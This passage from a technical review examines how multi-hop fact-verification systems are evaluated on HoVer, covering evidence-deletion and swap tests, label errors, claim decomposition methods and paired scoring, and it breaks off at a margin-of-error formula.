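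The study's most extreme result was on 81 questions from FRAMES, a dataset that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. With all the evidence supplied, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max answered 97.5% to 98.8% correctly. Removing one piece of evidence stopped them from answering correctly in only 6.6% to 8.1% of cases. Rewriting the questions with invented names and false trails raised that share to between 88.9% and 89.9%. A verifier could likewise keep accepting a HoVer claim after evidence is removed if it remembers the missing fact or can reach the same verdict another way.

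There is some evidence that reasoning models are worse at declining to answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares them with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. Those versions were generally better at recognising unanswerable questions than at answering the others. The reasoning models tended to be worse at recognising unanswerable questions, and wrote long chains of reasoning when they should have declined.

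According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a model can recognise that information is missing but continue reasoning and give an unsupported answer. The paper proposes making the model first decide whether the context is sufficient, and stop if it isn't. A deletion test on claims should therefore score the final verdict, even if the model's reasoning mentions the missing fact.

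In one experiment on multi-hop questions, *SAFE* (2026) removed a gold passage and trained a checking model to report missing evidence and write a search query for it. Rejecting everything would be less likely to pass here than in a test that only requires a refusal, because the model would also have to identify what was missing. For the Ford Fusion claim without the season's page, a good query would ask who was Rookie of the Year in 1997.

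### What a changed verdict can hide

Deleting evidence tests little on the half of HoVer's development claims that are labeled NOT-SUPPORTED, because removing evidence can't make a claim supported and so the correct verdict stays the same. For example, the claim about a Danish director of *Shanghai Noon* is still NOT-SUPPORTED without the sentence that calls Tom Dey American, because nothing shows that Dey is Danish. In a dataset with three labels, the correct verdict would change from refuted to undecided, but HoVer combines those two labels into one.

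A model that rejects every claim passes every deletion test on the supported claims. One model in the study by Qiu and colleagues nearly did this. It was a version of SciBERT, a BERT model for scientific text, and its training examples of insufficient evidence used sentences from predictable places in a document. It correctly labelled the insufficient evidence for all 114 paired claims, but was right only 0.6% of the time when the evidence was sufficient.

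A system can also answer "not enough information" for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues, whose system often gave this answer when it had all the evidence, describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the sentence that refutes this, and its written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it gave the verdict "supported". A validation rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". If an experimenter had deleted the refuting sentence and the system had given the same answer again, a test that checked only the second verdict would have counted it as a success.

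Scoring each claim with and without the deletion, and giving credit only when both verdicts are right, solves this problem. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, extend the idea to four versions of the same question:

1. Unrelated or weakly related evidence
2. Partial evidence, with a necessary fact missing
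3. Just enough evidence
4. Enough evidence, plus some that is redundant or irrelevant

The model should decline to answer the first two versions and answer the last two. The main score, flip accuracy, is the share of questions for which the model first prefers answering at the third version. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero. The fourth version is there to check that a model doesn't change its answer just because the text has changed.

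Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on such sets of questions and reached a flip accuracy of 80.7%. The same model trained only on sufficient evidence scored zero, because it answered every time. Even the better model kept its preference for answering in only 71.9% of the fourth versions, so extra text sometimes removed that preference. The same four versions would work for supported HoVer claims, with SUPPORTED in place of an answer.

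Redundant sentences are harder to handle. In the HoVer sample from Atanasova and colleagues, annotators judged 57 of the 600 deleted sentences unnecessary. The share was 2.5% when all three models rejected the claim and 22% when all three still accepted it. The overall share for claims of this kind therefore probably lies between those figures, depending on how often each response occurs. Without a human check, an experimenter would wrongly count some justified SUPPORTED verdicts as failures.

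A verifier can also use a memorized fact in place of the deleted sentence, as it can in the test for disconnected reasoning. An unchanged verdict then shows that the verifier did not depend on the sentence, but not that it failed to reason.

### Changing what the evidence states

Editing a sentence of the evidence can overcome some of these limits, because it can change the correct verdict in either direction. If the evidence said that Tom Dey was Danish, the unsupported claim about a Danish director would become supported, and a verifier that rejects every claim would get it wrong.

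VitaminC pairs a claim with two versions of a single evidence sentence that lead to different verdicts, as in its claim about Toyota Prius sales. A verifier that ignores the evidence therefore gets only one verdict in each pair right. The annotators were also told to avoid the evidence's wording, which makes word matching less useful.

Training on such pairs may make models more sensitive to details, but it doesn't ensure that they detect missing ones. When Atanasova and colleagues deleted phrases from VitaminC's evidence, a BERT model trained on VitaminC had a macro F1 of 58.5, about the same as a BERT model trained and tested on HoVer (58.2). Further training on examples with evidence removed raised the VitaminC model's score to 72.9. Each VitaminC claim is paired with a single sentence of evidence, so none of the VitaminC results concern combining documents.

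Zhang and colleagues tried to build a multi-hop equivalent from PolitiHop, the collection of political claims. For Hard PolitiHop, GPT-4 wrote a claim similar to the original, along with evidence that gave the new claim the opposite label. This new evidence then replaced the irrelevant sentences in the original article. The original claim's verdict should stay the same, so the test measures whether misleading text distracts a verifier.

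A BERT model that read the claim and all the sentences together fell from 76.0% to 71.5%. The team's method, Causal Walk, which looks for paths through the evidence, fell from 80.0% to 79.0%, a difference of two claims. But 149 of the 200 test claims are false, so answering "false" every time scores 74.5%. It would score the same on an earlier adversarial version by Ostrowski and colleagues if the labels are the same. On that version, BERT scored exactly 74.5% and Causal Walk scored 79.0%.

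Symmetric PolitiHop adds the new claims to the original ones so that the true and false labels balance. In one version, each claim has its own evidence, and in the other, the original claim and the new one share a combined set.

| Method | Without the new claims | Symmetric, own evidence | Symmetric, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEAR | 89.5% | 51.2% | 50.9% |
| CICR-graph | 87.7% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
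| CLEVER-graph | 86.6% | 52.1% | 53.2% |
| Causal Walk | 88.3% | 57.0% | 54.1% |

GEAR connects evidence sentences in a graph, and the next two methods adapt earlier techniques for reducing bias. Scores fall from nearly 90% to about chance level, but the four methods may have done little more than favour "false" on every test set. The percentages in the first column fit a test of 171 claims, and if 149 of those are false, always answering "false" would score 87.1% there and 50% on the symmetric sets. Favouring "false" would still be a serious failure, but it would not show whether the methods can combine evidence. Each claim also keeps the same label throughout, unlike in VitaminC, so the test can't show whether changing the evidence changes the verdict on the same claim.

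Swapping two details in the evidence would be a more informative edit for multi-hop claims. Take the made-up claim that *Shanghai Noon*, in which Roger Yuan appeared, was the directorial debut of an American born in 1965. The evidence gives 1965 as the birth year of the director, Dey, and 1961 as Yuan's, so it supports the claim. If the two years are swapped, the evidence contains all the same words and still mentions an American born in 1965. But that person is now Yuan rather than the director, so the evidence no longer supports the claim.

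| Verifier | Original evidence | Dey's year of birth deleted | Years of birth swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything, or relies on memory | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |
| Rejects everything | NOT-SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED |
| Looks for missing words, or checks parts separately | SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |
| Tracks who is who | SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED |
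| Right verdict | SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED |

Unlike the deletion, the swap distinguishes the third verifier from the fourth. No one seems to have published a swap test on HoVer. It would work only for claims whose evidence contains two facts of the same kind about different people or things. Where the gold evidence has only one, an experimenter could first add a sentence about someone else, such as one giving another actor's year of birth, and then make the swap.

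## Language models as verifiers: scores, label errors and written reasoning

The best language models outscore HoVer's original BERT verifier without special training on HoVer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the fullest comparison with evidence supplied, tested 12 language models and MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to check facts. It used 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including 300 HoVer claims split evenly between the two labels. OpenAI's o1 did best on HoVer, with a macro F1 of 85.3 when its prompt included nine worked examples. BERT's accuracy with gold evidence was 81.2%.

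The paper reports its HoVer scores in its main results and again in an appendix that shows the effect of correcting the labels. All the language models in this table received the nine examples.

| Verifier | Main results | Appendix, original labels | Appendix, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.6 | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 81.0 | 81.3 | 84.3 |
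| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0 | 79.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 78.3 | 78.0 | 81.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 74.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 |

The main results are supposed to use the corrected labels, but each is within 0.3 points of the score for the original labels. The score of 85.3 for o1 is therefore probably from before the corrections.

The team's own model, ClearCheck, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 75.6 on HoVer after training on a general inference dataset, and 81.0 after the team added 25,200 synthetic multi-hop examples. To make each example, a language model took a fact from a Wikipedia page, wrote a question about it and answered the question from another page. It repeated this process, then turned the collected facts into a claim. For unsupported claims, the team removed some of the supporting documents or changed a detail. The removed documents resemble the missing hops that Qiu and colleagues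 used in training, so ClearCheck may have improved by learning to detect gaps in the evidence, to connect facts, or both.

### What the models were given

The paper doesn't say whether the models received the gold sentences or whole articles for HoVer. Its prompt has space for a single "document". In one example that looks like a HoVer claim, about the Formula One manager Colin Kolles, the document joins passages from several Wikipedia pages and includes the colours of a team's cars, which are irrelevant to the claim. The models therefore probably read the full introductions of the supporting articles, which is harder than reading only the gold sentences.

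In another respect the test was easier than HoVer's development set. A language model first removed claims it considered too vague to check, and it removed 38 of 100 HoVer claims in a trial sample. The model was instructed to count a statement as ambiguous if it left out who performed an action or which thing it meant. HoVer's longer claims omit such details by design when they replace a name with a description, so the filter may have removed some of the claims that most require composition. The paper gives one score for all the HoVer claims, with no breakdown by hop count.

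Both models scored lower with a prompt that left out the nine examples. On the original labels, o1 scored 79.5 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 73.6, drops of 5.5 and 7.7 points. Some of this gap may come from the instructions rather than the examples, because the two prompts also set different standards. The prompt without examples tells the model to accept a claim that the document strongly implies, while the one with examples tells it to reject a claim if any of its information is missing. The stricter wording is closer to HoVer's own rules.

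These models date from early 2025 or before, and no one seems to have published comparable HoVer scores for the leading models of late 2026. Later papers mostly test smaller open models, which can score surprisingly low. In the 2026 paper *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Qwen3-14B was right on 57.5% of 2-hop claims, 54.9% of 3-hop claims and 48.3% of 4-hop claims. Qwen2.5 32B, an older but larger model, scored 73.7 in *Verifying the Verifiers* even without worked examples. Differences in the claims, prompts and evidence could explain more of that gap than differences between the models. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that their method, ReflectFact, beat the strongest of ten others by 3.32% in macro F1 on HoVer's development set. That shows progress within one experimental setup, but doesn't establish what the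 best current model can do.

### Claims with doubtful labels

*Verifying the Verifiers* also checked the labels. Four language models judged all 1,749 examples and explained their verdicts. If at least one disagreed with the original label, three automatic judges checked the explanation for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. This left 344 examples for people to inspect. Two annotators reviewed each one and decided that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were errors by the models.

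The annotators judged 19 of the 300 HoVer claims ambiguous. The paper gives no separate count of relabelled HoVer claims, and readers can't work one out from its totals because label changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Some cases were ambiguous because the document left out part of a name or the claim had two reasonable readings. Others were ambiguous because the verdict depended on outside knowledge or on how far a number could be rounded. For example, one document gave the average weight of an American man as 197.9 pounds, and the claim said "around 198".

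The corrections changed the models' ranking. In the comparison without worked examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine across all 14 benchmarks, even though its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. The score for o1 rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4. On HoVer alone, with worked examples, GPT-4o moved from sixth to third among the 12 language models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from fourth to joint seventh.

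Some of this change may come from the method. GPT-4o was one of the four models that helped find the doubtful labels, and the team left all four out of its own ranking comparison for that reason. The annotators also judged the models' explanations instead of starting from scratch, so a persuasive explanation could have swayed them. If all four models agreed with a wrong label, nobody would have looked at it.

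Without worked examples, o1 had a macro F1 of only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5. The team suggests that benchmarks label such cases inconsistently. Selection also helps explain the result, because an example could enter this set only if a capable model had disagreed with its label, so other capable models were likely to disagree too.

HoVer may have inherited further errors from HotpotQA. *SAFE* used a language model to search the gold passages of each HotpotQA question for a complete chain of evidence. The model found none for 2.6% of the training questions and 3.1% of the validation questions. Some of these were false alarms, but others may have had wrong answers or missing evidence. Such errors would carry over to the automatic SUPPORTED labels on HoVer's 2-hop claims.

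Small leads near the top are therefore hard to interpret. For a score of 85 on 300 claims, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, so o1's lead of 1.4 points over o3-mini on the original labels could be due to chance. A larger test would reduce that margin but wouldn't settle how to read an ambiguous claim. Two equally able verifiers could differ by 6.3 points if they read all 19 ambiguous HoVer claims in opposite ways.

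### Splitting a claim without losing the driver

Many language-model methods split a claim into smaller questions or statements and check them one by one. ProgramFC, the system of Pan and colleagues, does this by writing a short program. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, produces the program, and FLAN-T5 carries out the steps. One function answers a question, another checks a statement, and a third combines the results. A program for the 3-hop Ford Fusion claim might look like this:

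```
driver = Question("Who was Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season?")
fact_1 = Verify("{driver} drives a Ford Fusion in the Sprint Cup.")
fact_2 = Verify("Ford introduced the Fusion for the 2006 model year.")
label  = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2)
```

The program composes the facts by putting the first line's answer, "Patrick Carpentier", into the second line.

Splitting the claim carelessly loses the connection between its parts. Suppose Carpentier's page said that he drove a Dodge, and the evidence also included the page on Trevor Bayne, who did drive a Fusion. The claim would then be unsupported.

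| Step | Program that carries the name forward | Split that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who was the rookie? Patrick Carpentier | "A driver was Rookie of the Year in 1997": true of Carpentier |
| 2 | "Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion": false | "The driver drives a Ford Fusion": true of Bayne |
| 3 | "Ford introduced the Fusion for 2006": true | "Ford introduced the Fusion for 2006": true |
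| Verdict | NOT-SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |

Gold evidence can hide the fault in the careless split. With only the claim's own gold evidence, that split would probably get this right too, because Bayne's page would be missing and the evidence would mention no one who drives a Fusion.

Gong and colleagues describe the same fault in their own method, EACon. In their example, the claim is that a coach who had worked with the Seattle Seahawks was employed by the Cleveland Browns. A language model may turn this into the separate statement "The coach was an employee of the Cleveland Browns", which no longer identifies the coach. To address this, they show the model the original claim whenever it checks a part. With Vicuna-13B, an open language model, this raised macro F1 by 0.2 points for 2-hop claims, 3.9 for 3-hop claims and 7.7 for 4-hop claims.

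That pattern is consistent with longer claims losing more connections when split. But including the original claim also lets the model judge the whole claim at once, whichever part it was asked about. On the simpler claims of FEVEROUS-S, including the original lowered the score from 89.4 to 82.5.

Wang and Shu's method, FOLK, splits a claim about Lubabalo Kondlo into conditions to check. The first condition is only that Kondlo won a silver medal, which leaves out the Mind Games, the link between the medal and the rest of the claim. The follow-up question restores that link by asking what Kondlo won at the 2012 Games. The check can still work after a poor split if a later step recovers the missing connection.

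Replacing a description with a name can hide an error in the description. ReflectFact identifies a hidden entity by generating a question about it, answering the question from the evidence, and rewriting the claim with the name. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim about "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". The evidence identifies the film as *War Dogs*, which did not come out in 2017. Once the title replaces the description, the claim no longer contains the false year, so later steps can't catch it. ReflectFact therefore prompts the model to check each rewriting for inconsistencies, with a reminder that the task is fact-checking. To split a claim soundly, a method has to use the name in later steps and still check every detail of the description.

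### Gold evidence and retrieved evidence compared

Pan and colleagues tested the same methods with gold documents and with ten paragraphs retrieved by BM25. In the first row below, FLAN-T5 judged the whole claim at once, and in the next two it judged individual steps. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, had already been trained on FEVER and other inference data. No method used more than 20 HoVer examples. The figures are macro F1 scores.

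| Method | 2 hops, gold | 2 hops, retrieved | 3 hops, gold | 3 hops, retrieved | 4 hops, gold | 4 hops, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, whole claim | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.7 | 60.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| ProgramFC, one program | 74.1 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 65.7 | 59.2 |
| ProgramFC, vote of five | 75.7 | 70.3 | 68.5 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 57.7 |
| DeBERTa, whole claim | 77.2 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 56.0 |

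With gold evidence, programs look most useful on claims with the most hops. A vote of five programs beat FLAN-T5 by 2.0 points at two hops and 8.7 at four. With retrieved evidence, the lead at four hops shrank to 2.3 points. A program can pass the right name from one step to the next only if the evidence contains that name, and a search using the claim's words often misses the page that has it.

The best method also depends on the setting. DeBERTa led at two hops with gold evidence but fell behind ProgramFC with retrieved evidence. At four hops, voting raised scores with gold evidence and lowered them without it. A developer who uses gold-evidence scores to choose a system for real claims could pick the wrong one.

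The whole-claim methods have a smaller gap between gold and retrieved evidence at four hops than at two. Their gold scores at four hops are already within about ten points of guessing, so they have less room to fall. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that the methods cope better with poor retrieval on long claims.

### When splitting lowers the score

Gong and colleagues also ran ProgramFC on two open language models and compared it with asking each model about the whole claim. They used gold evidence throughout.

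| Model and method | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, whole claim | 64.1 | 64.6 | 59.6 |
| Vicuna-13B, ProgramFC | 66.1 | 60.4 | 56.7 |
| Vicuna-13B, EACon without the original claim | 68.4 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna-13B, EACon | 68.6 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, whole claim | 67.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, ProgramFC | 60.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, EACon | 73.2 | 69.4 | 67.8 |

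ProgramFC did worse than the plain question in five of six comparisons. Gong and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on a model's ability to write and run programs, and to its sensitivity to errors along the way. They were testing a rival to their own method, EACon, and Pan and colleagues had built ProgramFC around a model made for writing code. EACon has the same weakness: at three and four hops, it did worse without the original claim than not splitting the claim at all.

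*Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports mixed results for methods that break up the claim. With GPT-3.5, a direct verdict was right on 72.6%, 61.7% and 59.6% of claims with two, three and four hops, compared with 66.8%, 55.4% and 52.6% for ProgramFC. Three other methods that break up the claim also did worse than the direct verdict at every hop count. But with Qwen3-8B, ProgramFC improved on a direct verdict by 5 to 11 points. Qwen3-8B's direct verdicts were right on only 48.3% of 4-hop claims, so almost any workable procedure would have helped. The GPT-3.5 figures come from the methods' original settings and may not be strictly comparable.

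FOLK's results show how hard it is to settle this with small tests. FOLK scored 54.8 on 3-hop claims and 60.4 on 4-hop claims, compared with 51.0 and 52.9 for ProgramFC, but ProgramFC led on 2-hop claims by 71.0 to 66.3. Wang and Shu used only 100 claims per dataset to save money. Even if each hop count had 100 claims of its own, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Splitting can hurt even when no connection is lost. Suppose a claim has *n* true parts and the verifier accepts each one with probability *a*, independently of the others. A method that requires every part to pass accepts the claim with this probability:

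P(accept a supported claim) = *a*^*n*

If *a* is 95%, the method accepts 90% of supported claims with two parts, 81% with four and 66% with eight. Splitting claims more finely therefore makes the method more likely to reject a true claim. The same mistakes raise the score on unsupported claims, because a verifier that overlooks the false part may still reject the claim by wrongly rejecting a true part, and the benchmark counts that verdict as correct.

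*Reasoning-CV* (2025) adds that if a claim is split wrongly, even perfect verdicts on the parts can give the wrong verdict on the whole. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which the benefit of splitting varied with input length and verifier strength. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only when each part has evidence matched to it and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Gold evidence only partly meets the first condition, because the verifier usually receives all of it for every part and has to find the relevant piece.

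Verifiers can also make mistakes when a claim is not split. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the verifier tended to accept unsplit statements with several parts on partial evidence. GPT-4o made this mistake with the Colin Kolles claim, which calls him the "youngest son" of Romulus Kolles. It accepted the claim although the document did not support "youngest". Missed details like this made up 47% of the model errors in the audit by *Verifying the Verifiers*. Catching them requires careful reading of single facts, so a model's HoVer score may improve because it reads more carefully, even if it is no better at connecting documents.

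### What a reader can check in written steps

GPT-4o's written reasoning about Kolles shows where it made its mistake. Its summary changed the "youngest son" to "one of the sons", and the verdict follows from this weaker statement. The label alone would have shown only that the model was wrong. For multi-hop claims, written reasoning can show whether the model identified Carpentier after reading about the 1997 season and then looked for Carpentier's car, or found a rookie and a Ford driver without checking whether they were the same person.

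Written reasoning can also reveal errors behind a correct verdict, which scoring the verdict alone would miss. FOLK rightly rejected the Kondlo claim because the Mind Games began in December 2011, but its final explanation gave the date as December 2012.

According to *SAFE*, an analysis by Ishii and colleagues (2024) found that a substantial share of correct answers to multi-hop questions came from reasoning that the evidence did not fully support. *SAFE* tries to prevent this by checking each step before the model writes the next. It works on questions, not claims, and represents a step as two entities and a relation. For the Ford Fusion claim, the steps would be:

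- (1997 CART season, Rookie of the Year, Patrick Carpentier)
- (Patrick Carpentier, drives, Ford Fusion)

The second step begins with the name that ends the first. If it began with Bayne's name instead, the chain would be broken, and a reader or a program could detect the break. *SAFE* has a separate error type for steps that connect two entities without establishing the link between them. In one example, a model looked up a director's date of death before establishing which film that person had directed, and its final answer was the director's name, although the question asked for a film.

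The team tested five small and medium-sized language models on 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, with the gold passages among ten supplied.

| Who checks the steps | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 85.5% | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| The model that wrote them | 83.7% | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| A separately trained model | 90.3% | 75.6% | 85.6% |

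Asking a model to check its own work made it slightly worse on average. In one case, a model confused the hamlet of Eden with Lake Eden, and its own check missed the mistake. The separate checker still added about three points with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, on small samples. These results are a reason to be cautious about ReflectFact, in which a language model reviews its own steps, though ReflectFact uses different prompts and a different task.

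The checker may have done some of the work of connecting facts, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the original models had learned to do it. Its feedback included guidance on fixing bad steps, and this guidance alone produced nearly all the improvement. With Gemma 3 12B, for example, accuracy was 77.8% without a checker, 81.9% with only explanations of what was wrong, 85.5% with only guidance and 86.2% with both. The original model's first attempt at each step would be a better test of its ability than the corrected chain.

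### Rewarding the form of a chain

A developer can also train a verifier to write structured steps. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* presents a method in which the model lists facts from the evidence, the conclusions it draws from them, and which fact or conclusion each one depends on. Asking for this format without extra training often lowered accuracy. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on 2-hop claims fell from 57.5% to 47.2%.

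The team then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that has three parts. The first is for a correct verdict, and the last discourages chains that are too long or too short. The middle part is for structure:

structure reward = γ × tanh( (facts from the evidence − conclusions drawn) / δ )

Here γ and δ are constants, and tanh bounds the reward. The trained model scored 73.4% on 2-hop claims, 63.2% on 3-hop claims and 60.9% on 4-hop claims. Its 3-hop score is only 0.3 points above that of ProgramFC with the same base model.

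No part of the reward checks whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. A conclusion may enter the chain only if the items it depends on are already there, but it can still be false. The structure reward can even favour leaving out intermediate conclusions. For the 4-hop claim with the Marlboro 500, a model might list four facts and go straight to the verdict, which gives a difference of three between facts and conclusions. If it also wrote down which season ended with that race, who was rookie that season and whether that driver drives a Fusion, it would have four conclusions including the verdict, so the difference would be zero and the reward would be lower.

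The training examples have a similar weakness. A larger Qwen model wrote 10,539 chains, and the team discarded 96 for wrong verdicts and three for length. A chain with faulty steps but the right verdict stayed in. Fewer than 1% of the verdicts were wrong, which is surprising because Qwen models in the same paper were right on only about half of HoVer's claims. The main text does not explain the difference.

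### Whether the text produced the verdict

Even if a model's written reasoning has no errors, the model might not have used it to reach the verdict. It could have relied on memory of the claim, or matched the claim's words to the evidence, and then written a plausible explanation. *SAFE* cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) for evidence that language models' step-by-step explanations can misstate the reasons for their answers.

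*Verifying the Verifiers* reports that ClearCheck, which was trained to answer either with written reasoning or with a label alone, scored 84.3 with reasoning and 83.9 without it on the corrected HoVer labels. The model did about as well without writing any steps, so good reasoning beside a correct label doesn't prove that the label depended on it. The similar scores don't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant either, since the model may carry out similar steps internally when it gives only a label.

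Programs have an advantage here because the verdict is computed from the results of the steps. In ProgramFC, the final line combines the earlier results, so changing one of them can change the verdict. If the first step returned Bayne instead of Carpentier, the second step would check Bayne's car. The program therefore shows accurately how the results are combined, but not how the model reached each one. FLAN-T5 could name the rookie from memory, or confirm that Carpentier drives a Fusion because both names appear in the evidence. The record is even less reliable when EACon shows the model the original claim at every step, because the model may then be judging more than the current part.

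ReflectFact tries to separate a model's memory from the evidence by asking the model each question twice, once with the evidence and once without. If the answers match, the model has to answer again and quote the passage that supports its answer. Matching answers are not necessarily a fault, since memory and evidence should agree whenever both are right. The quotation lets a reader confirm that support exists, but the model may have found the passage after settling on an answer.

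## Which scores together would show composition

Several scores together can rule out most of the ways a verifier could do well without combining its evidence. Neither a high score with gold evidence nor a good written explanation is enough to show that it combined the evidence. For example, an invented verifier is right on 85% of claims with gold evidence, on a test set split evenly between the two labels. It might combine the evidence (the "combiner"), or it might accept any claim that no single sentence contradicts (the "conflict-spotter"). All the numbers in this table are made up.

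| Test | Combiner | Conflict-spotter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with gold evidence | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy with the claim only | 52% | 62% |
| Accepted claims that it rejects once one essential sentence is gone | 90% | 30% |
| Unsupported claims it rejects when each part is true, but of different entities | 85% | 13% |
| Accuracy with distractors added | 83% | 76% |
| Accuracy in open retrieval | 71% | 70% |

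Both verifiers accept 85% of supported claims. Suppose one in ten unsupported claims is a mix-up, in which every part is true of someone in the evidence but not of the same person. The combiner rejects 85% of mix-ups and 85% of other unsupported claims. The conflict-spotter rejects only 13% of mix-ups but 93% of the others, which gives the same total:

0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 93% = 85%

The two verifiers also score almost the same with open retrieval. Suppose the search finds all the evidence, along with some distractors, for 60% of claims, and on the rest each verifier scores what it would with the claim alone. The combiner then scores 0.6 × 83% + 0.4 × 52%, or 71%, and the conflict-spotter scores 0.6 × 76% + 0.4 × 62%, or 70%. The scores are close because distractors lower the conflict-spotter's accuracy more, but it is more accurate with the claim alone.

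The deletion test separates the two clearly, but training could change that. If the conflict-spotter were trained on incomplete evidence, it might learn to check that each part of a claim has a match, and its score could rise from 30% to 90%. It would still accept most mix-ups, because every part of a mix-up has a match.

### A paired score for supported claims

A verifier passes a supported claim if it accepts the claim with all the gold evidence and rejects it when any one sentence that annotators judged essential is removed. The paired score is the share of supported claims that the verifier passes. If each hop has one essential sentence, a claim with *k* hops requires *k* + 1 correct verdicts, so random guessing passes it with probability (1/2)^(*k* + 1). The scores below are for invented verifiers and assume that each verifier's responses to different deletions are independent.

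| Verifier | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts, or always rejects | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Conflict-spotter | 7.7% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Combiner | 68.9% | 62.0% | 55.8% |

The conflict-spotter does worse than random guessing because it still accepts claims after a deletion. The combiner's score falls by 13 points between two hops and four, although it detects 90% of deletions at every length. A lower paired score on longer claims therefore does not by itself show that the verifier reasons less well about them. Reporting the share of single deletions the verifier detects would help show whether it does.

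The annotators' check matters more for claims with more hops. If 5% of the deleted sentences were redundant, a perfect verifier would correctly keep accepting the claim after those deletions, and so would be marked as failing on about 19% of 4-hop claims.

No one seems to have published this score for HoVer, but the idea is well established. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to test examples, usually changing the right answer, and counted how often a model got every version right. They estimate that, for many datasets, one person can produce around 1,000 such examples in about a week. Qiu and colleagues' paired test on scientific claims has one insufficient version per claim, but a multi-hop test needs one for each essential sentence.

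Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, calculated how much accuracy limits this kind of score. If a model gets *a* answers right across *n* pairs, the number of pairs it gets fully right is at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2. A model that gets 170 answers right across 100 pairs, an accuracy of 85%, could get between 70 and 85 pairs fully right. The range is wider for multi-hop claims. A 4-hop claim has five versions, so a verifier that is right on 85% of all versions could have a paired score between 25% and 85%. A verifier that accepts 85% of supported claims with gold evidence could have any paired score from 0% to 85%.

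Accuracy is still worth reporting beside the paired score. Johnson and Marasović compared two models from the study by Gardner and colleagues that got 17.3% and 17.6% of pairs fully right but had accuracies of 55.3% and 40.1%. If each model's right answers had been spread randomly across the pairs, the models would have got about 31% and 16% of pairs fully right. The more accurate model was therefore much less consistent than its accuracy would suggest.

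### Hop count, label and evidence format

A single score for all of HoVer can hide a failure on its longest claims. The 4-hop claims make up 26% of the development set, so a verifier could score 10 points lower on them and lose only 2.6 points overall.

Papers should also report results separately for each label. A verifier that accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 75% of unsupported ones has an accuracy of 85%, and so does one with those two figures reversed. But the paired score can reach 95% for the first verifier and only 75% for the second. Success on unsupported claims is also weaker evidence of composition, because finding one false detail is often enough to reject a claim.

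A paper should state exactly what the verifier received, including whether the input was marked sentences or whole documents, in what order, and what replaced any deleted text. It should also state whether page titles were included, because Wikipedia sentences often refer to their subject with a pronoun. "It was the recipient of seven Academy Awards" is little help in checking a claim about *Schindler's List* without the page title.

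The most relevant published guidance on evidence conditions is probably a checklist by Qiu and colleagues for benchmarks with a "not enough information" label. It asks researchers to report:

- how they made each example of insufficient evidence
- whether surface features such as length give the label away
- which examples people have checked, with error margins for small samples
- scores for each kind of insufficient evidence, including the worst
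- how often the model wrongly answers "supported" or "refuted"
- which model they used and how they trained it

HoVer has no such label, but a deletion test creates the same kind of example, so most of the checklist applies. Qiu and colleagues also recommend at least one easy kind of insufficient evidence as a control and one harder kind that people have checked. For multi-hop claims, they suggest removing one of the necessary facts. The checklist doesn't cover hop counts or mix-ups.

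### Sampling error on HoVer

Small differences between scores may be due to the choice of claims. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent claims, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

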